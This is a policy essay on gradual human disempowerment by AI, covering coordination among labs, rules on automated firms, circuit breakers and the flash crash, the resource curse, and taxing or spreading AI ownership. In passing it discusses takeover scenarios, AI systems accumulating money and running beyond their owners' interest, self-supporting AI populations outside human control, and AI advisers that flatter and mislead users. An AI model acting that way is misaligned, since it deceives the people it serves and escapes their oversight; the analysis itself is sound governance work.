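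Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. David Sacks, who helps to lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that a large company with one family of models can absorb fixed compliance costs that the makers of many small custom models can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR, an evaluator of the kind Amodei favours, gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

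These are fair complaints about how a law might turn out. Congress could address most of them by applying the rules only to companies above a very high threshold of computing power and by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. But safety advocates also worry about the small models this would exempt, especially those with open weights.

In September, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman that their two companies were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked without anyone's permission. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports him up to a point, because two firms in its model can restrain each other if the danger is great enough and each can see what the other is doing. But AI companies keep their best models private for months, and there are more than two of them. Sacks also urged the pair to agree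 not to build superintelligence, yet dismissed their request for relief from antitrust law, which exists to stop leading competitors from agreeing to hold back. A law that covers every American developer avoids both problems. By early December, though, the companies had only the voluntary accord they had signed at the White House on 29 September.

### How many people have to agree?

Coordination may be easier than all this suggests. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI could be catastrophic, yet carry on as if the race left them no choice. They are rich, clever and very good at getting what they want. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail if all four decided on one, and what would stop them from approaching the leader of China.

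Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's proposals on coups, makes a similar argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubts that competition alone could push everyone out of power. A few dozen people control the leading companies and states, and truthful AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, and cooperation can be stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each side can retaliate against cheating. Governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help with negotiations. Davidson thinks that AI taking over or a few people seizing extreme power is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite solving alignment.

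Davidson assumes that alignment works, so his argument is much weaker for the present race. Today's leaders have no superintelligent adviser they can trust to tell them that the next model is too dangerous, and they disagree about how dangerous it is. His argument fits a later period better, when alignment has been solved and only the competition remains.

The number of participants could also grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With so many, the least cautious may decide the outcome. Most of these projects were never near the frontier, and as long as frontier AI needs enormous data centres, an agreement should need only a handful of signatories. If more efficient algorithms or stolen weights let dozens of developers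 catch up, a handful will not be enough. In trying to build the most convincing version of the agentless story, Davidson also imagines about twenty leading companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds more adapting their models for sale.

The same race can therefore fit a leader-centred or an agentless story, depending on how many people have to agree and whether they can check on one another. While only a few people have to agree, competition is a poor excuse, and persuading them to sign an agreement is realistic. It is also urgent, because the number may grow. But a treaty between frontier AI developers would do little about the thousands of ordinary companies in Critch's Production Web, which automate with existing software.

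## Regulating automated firms and markets

Rules on the use of AI would cover the ordinary companies that a treaty between developers would leave out. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may do by itself in certain fields, and restrict its ownership of assets and participation in markets. Liability law and automatic trading halts are older tools that might also help.

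Each of these rules would interrupt an agentless failure, such as the Production Web, at a different step, so which rule would help depends on how far the failure has gone.

### Where each rule would act

A rule that humans must make critical decisions would apply at the start, when managers hand over control. The EU has had one since 2018. Its General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to let a machine alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a German credit-scoring agency, that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass the score along.

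The bank can still have an employee review each application too quickly for the review to matter. A loan officer who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that oversight is worth much once reviewers know they make worse decisions than the AI and could lose their jobs for slowing it down. He is probably right about routine decisions. The rule looks more promising for a few large decisions, such as closing a water plant or giving software control of a company's spending, because a board can spend a week on each.

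Limits on ownership would act later, when automated businesses start to accumulate resources. An AI system with its own money could rent computing power, pay people to act for it and keep running after its owner lost interest. Utah passed a law in 2024 that stops the state from recognising AI as a legal person, which makes it hard for AI to own anything there in its own name. But the firms in the Production Web have human boards throughout the story, so they could obey such a law the whole time. People could also act as nominal owners for an AI system, and Mowshowitz expects many to agree.

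Limits on trading may be easier to enforce, because an AI system usually needs a bank, an exchange or a payment network to trade, and any of these can refuse an order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a Mastercard service that began in Australia in January 2026. Cardholders can authorise an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) to buy things for them, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. A regulator could use that information to cap what agents spend without a person's approval, though agents could avoid the cap by paying in cryptocurrency.

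If a company is liable for the harm its AI does, it gains less by cutting corners when it automates. From 9 December 2026, an updated EU directive is due to make producers of defective software, including AI, liable for injuries and property damage even if they were not careless. This rule suits cases like a medical program that recommends the wrong dose, but it is a poor fit for an agentless failure, where the software does what its buyers wanted and may have no defect.

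There may also be no obvious defendant, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, some harms result from many reasonable actions with no decisive contributor. They propose signed records and verifiable identities, so that investigators can trace an AI agent's actions back to a person or organisation. This would help when one company caused the damage and the evidence is scattered among several others. But if ten thousand firms each take a little too much water, perfect records would only confirm that each took a little, and a cap on the total would work better.

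Circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading after a sharp price move, act when automated systems are reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. They have been in use much longer than the other rules, at least in finance.

### One crash, two diagnoses

At about 2.40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, fell 5% in five minutes, then recovered within the next ten. During the recovery, hundreds of individual shares and funds fell to a penny or less before rebounding. At the worst point, US shares had lost roughly $1 trillion in value. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) explains how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where Berman was an official, and the futures regulator, the CFTC, worked out what had happened.

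At 2.32 an institution began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth over $4 billion. Its selling program had no price or time limit and sold faster than ordinary buyers could keep up. Orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2.40, and to about 1,000 some four minutes later.

High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within milliseconds, then began passing contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official findings that in about 15 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Trading volume was high even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

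The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price began to climb. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to place orders. Individual shares kept falling because many trading firms had pulled out. The firms told investigators they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes.

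In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". But nearly five years after the 2010 flash crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply and demand. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* records that he pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted manipulating the E-Mini market from at least January 2009 to April 2014 and making at least $12.8 million from it. The original 22 charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he got a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other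 cheats.

That help seems to have been the prosecution's main benefit. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that the government used what Sarao taught it to reprogram its detection software, and that prosecutors later charged more than a dozen people with spoofing. It is much less clear that catching him made another crash less likely. He spoofed for more than a year before the crash and four years after it, with no similar crash in those years. Economists who simulated the day thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. Even if he had traded honestly, the market would still have faced the huge sale and the lack of buyers.

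The other remedy was a trading pause that applied to everyone. Before the crash, many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times and left the remaining traders without anyone to trade with. Within months of the crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares that moved 10% or more in five minutes. Berman reported that about a dozen stocks had been paused by October and considered the trial a success. But he conceded that price limits treat "only the symptom", since a large order could still overwhelm a thin market.

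The exchanges also rewrote the market-wide halts, which dated from 1988. None of them had triggered on 6 May 2010, according to the official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the version the exchanges adopted in 2012. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops for the day. The index was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May, so the new rule would have stopped trading that afternoon.

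The new halts triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The working group, made up of exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found them effective. The index still closed down more than 7% on three of the four days, including a 12% fall on one of them. These falls don't show that the halts failed, because the pandemic was doing real economic damage that a halt couldn't prevent. For the same reason, March 2020 is a poor test of whether halts stop trading programs from setting off one another's selling.

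Halts can also make a fall worse. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear getting stuck during a halt sell before it starts and so bring it closer. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, adds that the same researchers found this pattern in E-Mini trading between 2013 and 2020, when prices became more volatile as the market neared the threshold. China set its first threshold at 5% in January 2016, and abolished the breaker after the market hit that threshold on two of the first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that those halts increased volatility and delayed price discovery.

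The five-second trading pause of 2010 is probably the best evidence for putting circuit breakers between automated systems. Little news could have arrived in five seconds, so the recovery suggests that the programs' reactions to one another caused the trouble. But it is only one case, and accidents in finance are unusually easy to reverse compared with, for example, the draining of a reservoir. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of that afternoon's trades.

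### AI agents outside finance

Reid and colleagues expect AI agents to bring similar feedback to ordinary markets. If millions of people let agents choose their electricity supplier, a small price cut by one supplier could make all the agents switch to it at once. Unable to meet the demand, that supplier would raise its price, and the agents would all move to the next cheapest, which would then do the same. The market would keep swinging between suppliers even though every agent was working properly.

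Proposed remedies include a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, cooling-off periods before deals become final, and circuit breakers that trip when too many agents do the same thing at once. A marketplace that sets terms for its members could impose all of these, but nobody can impose them on the open internet. If a fault spreads through tools and registries that many platforms share, no single operator can halt it, and an operator that tried might lack legal protection for the interruption. It is also difficult to count the participants. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million of them, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them.

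Automated competitors can also do harm without a crash. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no means of communicating, but pricing software can learn by itself that rivals match every price cut, which makes cutting prices unprofitable. This may be the best-documented case of agentless harm, though a small one. There is no conspirator to prosecute, and the companies that could stop the harm profit from it, so Reid and colleagues want the marketplace to require monitoring.

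Most of this is still anticipatory. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents to one another, and most agents that dealt with customers did narrow, closely controlled jobs. That is a good reason to start now, since they expect shared breakers and monitoring to be far cheaper to build before agents are widespread. Their framework does not cover gradual disempowerment. They observe that each replacement of human judgement can look reasonable and stay well controlled, and that the loss barely shows up in a company's assessment of its own risks.

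### Signs of lost influence

A circuit breaker is triggered by a sudden change in a number. In a slow agentless failure, the economy may still be growing well, so regulators would need other indicators. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI spends without supervision. In culture, they would track the share of the most popular material that people still create. In politics, they would track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law.

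Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Neither figure would show whether managers had handed their decisions to software, because a manager who approves all its recommendations still draws a salary and spends it. Legislation was getting longer well before AI could draft any, so its length is weak evidence of AI's influence. AI's share of GDP is hard to define, because someone has to decide how much of a product to credit to AI when people and software made it together.

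Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on 177,000 tools that AI agents use to reach other software. The proportion with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. This indicator is narrow, and it measures who does the work rather than who makes the decisions. But a regulator who checked once a year would have seen almost no AI authorship at the first check, and by the second most of the change would already have happened.

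Company records or routine interviews with staff could show how often managers reject an AI system's recommendations. A rate near zero could mean that managers approve recommendations without checking them, or that the AI is right nearly every time. An inspector could find out which by planting some bad recommendations and seeing whether anybody catches them.

Regulators would still have to know what level should worry them. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically weakened as an open research question. Regulators who wait for certainty could act only after the automated firms have become indispensable. But setting the threshold too low could discredit the whole idea, as China's 5% limit did.

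### Evasion

These rules cost companies money because they forbid profitable activities. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Suppose that keeping humans in charge of lending costs a bank $50 million a year, and that inspectors catch one cheating bank in ten each year. A bank that cares only about money will cheat unless the fine is above $500 million. If better AI raises the cost of obeying to $200 million, the fine has to rise above $2 billion. If the legislature sets the fine once and never raises it, the rule will stop deterring banks as AI improves, which is when it matters most. Companies will also have more money by then to lobby for the rule's repeal.

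Companies can also legally avoid a rule by moving the work to a country that doesn't have it. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the countries that give up the most human control have the strongest economies and their people have the least power. Without international coordination, they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, though they think these may be important steps towards something better.

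Mowshowitz argues that if the world can't limit the development of AI, it has little hope of limiting its use. Limits on development have to bind the few organisations that can afford enormous data centres, while limits on use have to bind every country, company and person who could gain by letting AI make decisions. Limiting use, he argues, would take coordination on an unprecedented scale and much more intrusive rules.

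The best reply is that a limit on use can succeed in one country even if it fails in another. A country can insist on human bankers at home even if its neighbour lets AI run its banks, whereas everyone may suffer if one country ignores a ban on building superintelligence. Hospitals, farms and power grids can't easily move abroad, and foreign companies that want to sell to a country's residents generally have to follow its rules. Regulators also don't have to watch everybody. The American trading halts bind millions of investors, but they work because a small number of exchanges enforce them. Payment networks and land registries could enforce limits on spending and ownership in the same way.

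This reply works for local services, but less well for goods that cross borders. If a country keeps people in charge of its factories, cheaper imports may fill its shops, and it would then have to choose between tariffs and factory closures. The reply is weakest for armies, because an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. In those cases, Mowshowitz seems right that limiting use is the harder task.

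## Keeping human economic and political bargaining power

Limits on what AI may do require giving up more as AI improves, so Kulveit and colleagues also look for ways to keep people influential in a society that could run without them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, boycotts and purchases, and partly because all three would stop working without human labour and thought. This dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and people easily overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

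A government that leaves its people hungry or uneducated loses production, tax revenue and capable soldiers, even if it never holds an election. Once AI can do people's jobs, a government can neglect its people without these losses. This can happen without anyone wishing people harm. Companies replace staff because AI is cheaper, governments do it because rival states are doing it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks.

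Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but decide less and less, while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because automated businesses outbid them.

### What people can refuse to provide

A company that needs workers has to pay them and listen when they threaten to strike. Workers kept this bargaining power in the past because machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. The policy group ARI (2025) reports that many economists expect the same to happen again. But AI may also be better than people at whatever new work appears.

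Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simple model in which the share of tasks that only humans can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so high early pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe. The proposed remedy is to subsidise human participation or build AI that works best alongside a person.

According to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, personal income and payroll taxes provide 84% of US federal revenue. A government that depends on these taxes has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, since healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI produced most of the income, a tax on AI revenue could replace the lost revenue, but it would not restore that selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

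Businesses depend on people spending their wages, so they produce things people want, such as coffee and houses. Without wages, people would buy less, and firms would do better selling to one another. Land and energy could then become too expensive for most people, even if entertainment cost almost nothing. The usual remedy is an income that doesn't depend on work, either a state payment or a return on capital that people own.

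Finally, rulers need people to obey them. A government that mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks mutiny or a coup. Automated forces would remove that risk, and automated surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it began. No proposal fully replaces the power to disobey. Forethought suggests putting many junior officers in charge of a few machines each, which would preserve some of that power. Kulveit and colleagues hope to compensate for its loss with faster democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individuals.

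The remedies for lost taxes and lost spending both preserve income without preserving bargaining power. Workers who are unhappy with their government can stop working, but people who live on state payments have no work to withhold. Income and bargaining power are easy to confuse because they have gone together for so long.

### What oil did to democracy

Some governments already need little of their people's money because they rely largely on outside income, usually from oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so people have less reason to demand a say and less power to insist on one. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums this up as "no taxation, no representation".

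Researchers have disagreed about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, suspected that earlier studies had mistaken a correlation for a cause. A repressive government might scare off other industries and leave its country dependent on oil, or something in the country's history might explain both the oil dependence and the repression. They collected data from 1800 to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about a country that never changes. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered politically.

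Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with significant oil income became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries without significant oil income became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. That comparison sets the threshold for significant income at $100 per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the countries below it were five times as likely to become democracies.

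Haber and Menaldo could not have detected a curse in most of the two centuries they studied, because nobody produced oil before 1860 and as late as 1949 only four countries passed the $100 mark. They were also right that most of their 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had democratized further and faster.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world nationalised their oil. Until then, a handful of Western companies had kept most of the profits, so oil began to protect dictators only after nationalisation gave them the money.

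In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) wrote that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. Ross had argued for the theory for more than a decade, so it helps that Lall reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Lall filled gaps in the data with several sets of plausible estimates instead of discarding incomplete records, and again found a resource curse that began after the nationalisations.

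*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was also becoming more democratic, so that count alone proves little. But after fifteen years the countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Rulers seem to give citizens more say when they need citizens' money again.

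The later studies are more convincing, but they show that oil money helps existing dictatorships survive, which is a narrower claim than the one the argument about AI depends on. The United States and Canada have produced a lot of oil for generations without becoming dictatorships, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil. So the evidence gives little reason to expect an established democracy to collapse just because its government finds a new source of money.

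But oil mainly replaces taxes. Even the richest oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, police and doctors, and AI could replace them too. No historical case shows what happens when a government can do without all of these people.

The timing of the oil curse is a problem for anyone who wants to tax AI, because a heavy tax on a few AI companies would give governments the kind of income that oil states gained in the 1970s. Political Violence at a Glance points out that governments can easily capture oil because it is produced on a huge scale in a few places. The same is true of the largest data centres. Leaving the profits with the companies would not help most people either. But the history of oil suggests that a government that collects its AI income from millions of owners will have more reason to listen to them than one that collects it from five companies.

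### Taxing AI and spreading its ownership

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that once AI produces the wealth, powerful people and institutions lose their incentive to invest in everybody else. They named this problem after the oil curse. They propose averting AI catastrophes, diffusing AI widely so that people remain useful, and democratising institutions so that they serve people who are no longer useful.

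The most direct financial remedy is a tax. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on AI revenue to pay for redistribution and subsidies for human participation. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* develops Sam Altman's 2021 proposal for a tax on company shares. Congress would pass the tax in advance, but it would take effect only if an index of job disruption showed a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression.

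The trigger makes the tax easier to accept, and voters could demand the tax while the economy still needs their work. But a legislature could later repeal it. By the time the tax took effect, the companies paying it would be much richer, and the people receiving the money would have much less bargaining power.

Ownership might preserve people's bargaining power for longer. Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund) that would hold public stakes in highly automated companies and have to pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. They also suggest a constitutional duty to meet basic needs, which would be harder to repeal than an ordinary law. They want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards before anyone is tempted to allow it.

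A government could still raid a national fund or appoint compliant managers. Shares that individuals own are harder to confiscate, because the government would have to take them openly from millions of people. But individuals can also lose their shares more easily. Drago and Laine note that Russia's rapid move to capitalism in the 1990s let a few oligarchs acquire much of the country's wealth. People who have just lost their jobs may sell their shares cheaply, so a plan for individual ownership probably needs to restrict sales.

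The most unusual proposal in *The Intelligence Curse* is to give every person AI agents that closely follow that person's own judgement, taste and knowledge. The agents would earn money for their owner, and the state would tax the owner's income instead of the agents' activity. Government revenue would again pass through millions of citizens, which partly addresses the worry about oil. But companies would have a reason to hire a personal agent only while its owner contributes something that their own AI lacks. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which gives him a commercial interest in privacy-preserving AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

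### Keeping people in work

To delay the point when people stop being useful, Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that increase what people can do rather than agents that replace them. They also want individuals and small firms to keep control of their data, because even a very capable AI system can't use information it doesn't have.

Price also matters, because a company can afford $20,000 a year for AI that replaces a skilled employee, but few employees could afford the same AI to compete with the company. Open weights would help lower such prices. Drago and Laine admit that none of these measures would work forever, but the measures would give people time to gain a stake in the AI economy and to organise politically while employers and governments still need them.

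They probably overestimated how much time there is. In April 2025 they used measurements by the evaluator METR to project that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Kokotajlo has since pointed out that the length of coding tasks AI can complete on its own appears to be growing faster than exponentially, although the pace is hard to measure because the best models are now too capable for METR's test. People whose work is less clearly defined and depends more on context may have more time than programmers.

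Governments could also require or pay employers to keep workers. In 2026 Brookings, a Washington think tank, described new state-level policies such as a "right to retraining" and rules that keep a human in the loop when companies automate. It considered them promising but not yet widely understood.

Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and an AI system that does the same job equally well costs $10,000. A subsidy of $50,000 makes the employee just as cheap. Even if the AI became free, the subsidy would never have to exceed $60,000, which a fast-growing economy could afford.

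An employer who keeps someone only for a subsidy loses nothing when that person goes on strike. The employee has an income and perhaps a sense of purpose, but no more leverage than somebody living on a state payment. Subsidies would do more for bargaining power in jobs where a refusal has consequences, such as those of judges and police officers, but governments that want fewer refusals are unlikely to subsidize those jobs first.

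### Faster democracy and AI delegates

The vote doesn't depend directly on anyone's economic usefulness, so it may be the most valuable thing people keep. Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes to become faster, more representative and harder to undermine. Drago and Laine fear that a head of government with good AI could act so quickly that courts and legislatures would only review actions already taken. They propose speeding up both institutions, reforming campaign finance, and using AI to track which companies lobbied for a law and what changes they wanted.

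AI could also give politicians a more detailed picture of what people want than polls do. Drago and Laine mention an early attempt, the AI Objectives Institute's Talk to the City. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to their essays, recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people drawn by lot. Lobbyists can't cultivate these members years in advance, and AI could help the members understand a complicated bill. But an assembly has influence only if the government follows its decisions.

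Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run, because a government that responds instantly to public opinion is more exposed to whatever shapes that opinion. This exposure matters a great deal if AI produces most of what people read and watch.

An AI delegate would act for one person. It could read proposed laws, explain how they would affect that person, object to them and negotiate with other people's delegates, as fast as the AI systems that companies and governments use. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated state.

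The AI delegate has to be loyal and honest, and people have to want honesty, because a delegate that flattered and misled them would make things worse. In Davidson's attempt at the most plausible version of gradual disempowerment, people choose AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. They dismiss anyone with a more truthful system and ignore rigorous studies showing that their own AI misleads them.

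Even a perfect delegate can only use the leverage a person already has. A government that can safely ignore ten million citizens can also ignore their delegates. Delegates would be most valuable early on, while the government still needs people's cooperation, because they could help workers and voters organise and secure lasting rights in exchange for it.

### Moving the problem to the state

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can simply shift the burden onto the second. Suppose AI takes most jobs, the economy stops providing people with an income, and the government taxes AI to give everyone money. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. They have little bargaining power if it threatens to cut their payments.

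The same thing can happen with culture. If governments protect people from manipulative AI by controlling what it may tell them, they gain power over what people believe. If people get more direct control over the government to prevent this, AI-driven changes in culture can influence the government more easily. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

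Pensioners do quite well in most rich democracies, even though they depend on governments that don't need their work. This seems to be because they vote in large numbers, their working children would object if the government abandoned them, and nearly everyone expects to grow old. In an automated economy the children would be living on state payments too, so both generations would have to rely mostly on their votes for protection.

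This is a reason to choose the form of redistribution carefully, not to reject it, since people without wages or payments would be even worse off. A government can cut a discretionary monthly payment more easily than it can take back property people already own. Several sources of income are also safer than one, provided the same officials don't control them all.

### Would people keep the capital?

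Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that people would lose their wages but the income from AI would go to its owners, who would be human. Competition doesn't force them to give up ownership, because an investor can let AI make every decision and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, they would be easy to copy, so competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

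Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers. The owners would also have most of the money to spend on culture, so culture hostile to humans would be hard to sell. Davidson adds that letting aligned AI make decisions could be good for people, since it might serve their interests better than they would.

This would not save everyone's bargaining power. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, so he thinks power concentration is more likely. Owners, executives and senior officials would keep their influence while everyone else gradually lost theirs, even if none of the winners had set out to seize power.

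In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2025) doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. They seemed ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in some countries without violence, most famously in England.

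Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily invest in. Landlords also knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly all the tenant's surplus. They could not tell what a factory would earn, so the industrialist kept more. Investors in an AI economy would face the same difficulty, and the AI systems managing their companies would understand the business far better than they did.

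The losses would compound. Suppose people own the whole economy, and 1% of their share passes to independent AI systems in each round of investment. After *n* rounds people own 0.99ⁿ of the economy, which falls below half after 69 rounds. If 10% passes each time, it takes only seven. Faster growth would shorten the rounds. Millidge thinks established owners usually capture less than half of the value a new economy creates.

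This arithmetic leaves out taxes, which are essential to Davidson's case. If a fraction *l* of human capital leaks to AI systems each round and governments return a fraction *t* of AI-owned capital to people, the AI share settles at *l*/(*l* + *t*). With a 1% leak and a 10% tax, AI systems end up with about 9% of the economy. With a 50% leak and the same tax, they end up with 83%. The result also depends on whether governments keep collecting the tax from AI systems that have become rich enough to resist it.

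Readers disputed the history in Millidge's essay. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still richer than average. Others replied that this comparison counts only surviving families and ignores the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Nobles made up roughly 2% of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and very few of their descendants can live on rent from land today.

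A better objection is that the industrialists were independent people who kept their profits. If the aristocrats had owned perfectly loyal industrialists and workers in proportion to their capital, they would probably have kept their share of the new economy. Owners of aligned AI would be in roughly the same position. Millidge more or less accepts this point, since his main recommendation is to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. He sees little economic reason to build such AI, but expects some to appear eventually through research, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

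The two agree on a good deal, but they still disagree about whether AI will remain somebody's property and whether owners can control managers who are much cleverer than they are. The aristocrats are an imperfect guide to either question because they lost their power to other humans. Their decline fits Davidson's prediction of a new human elite at least as well as it fits a takeover by machines. The answer matters less to the majority than to the rich, because the majority own little capital and lose their bargaining power either way.

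The two views also differ on when to act. Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is reasonable if people keep the power to respond. But people need political strength to secure taxes, ownership rights and constitutional guarantees, and they will have less of it once employers and governments can do without them.

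### Work under Plan A

*AI 2040* shows that much of this problem can remain after a successful agreement. The deal between the United States and China holds and AI does not take over, yet only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The government compensates Americans with a citizen's dividend, which reaches $1 million per person by 2035, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. People outside the United States get less, and they can't vote for the government that decides the amount.

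Kokotajlo, who led the work on the plan, recognises the danger that governments will care less about people who need support but no longer contribute economically. Plan A's open research and many competing developers reduce this danger by making it hard for any single company or official to take control. Americans would also keep their votes and might become rich enough to buy assets of their own. But the deal with China would not protect the dividend paid to citizens, because it would give Beijing grounds to object if Washington secretly trained a forbidden model, but not if Washington stopped the payments.

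## Measures against one failure that make the other more likely

The deal in *AI 2040* stops a race but does nothing to protect the citizens who live on its proceeds. Some remedies have a worse flaw, because they prevent one failure but make another more likely. Measures against racing tend to give more power to whoever runs the remaining projects, and measures against concentrated power tend to add competitors.

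### One project or several

Companies that merge their AI projects no longer have to cut corners to beat one another. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether Western countries should therefore put all their work on AGI into one project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do.)

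They think the gain in safety could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and a government could restrain several companies by regulating them. Rivals also do some good by looking for faults in one another's systems, publishing safety research to seem more responsible, and selling safer products if customers can tell the difference.

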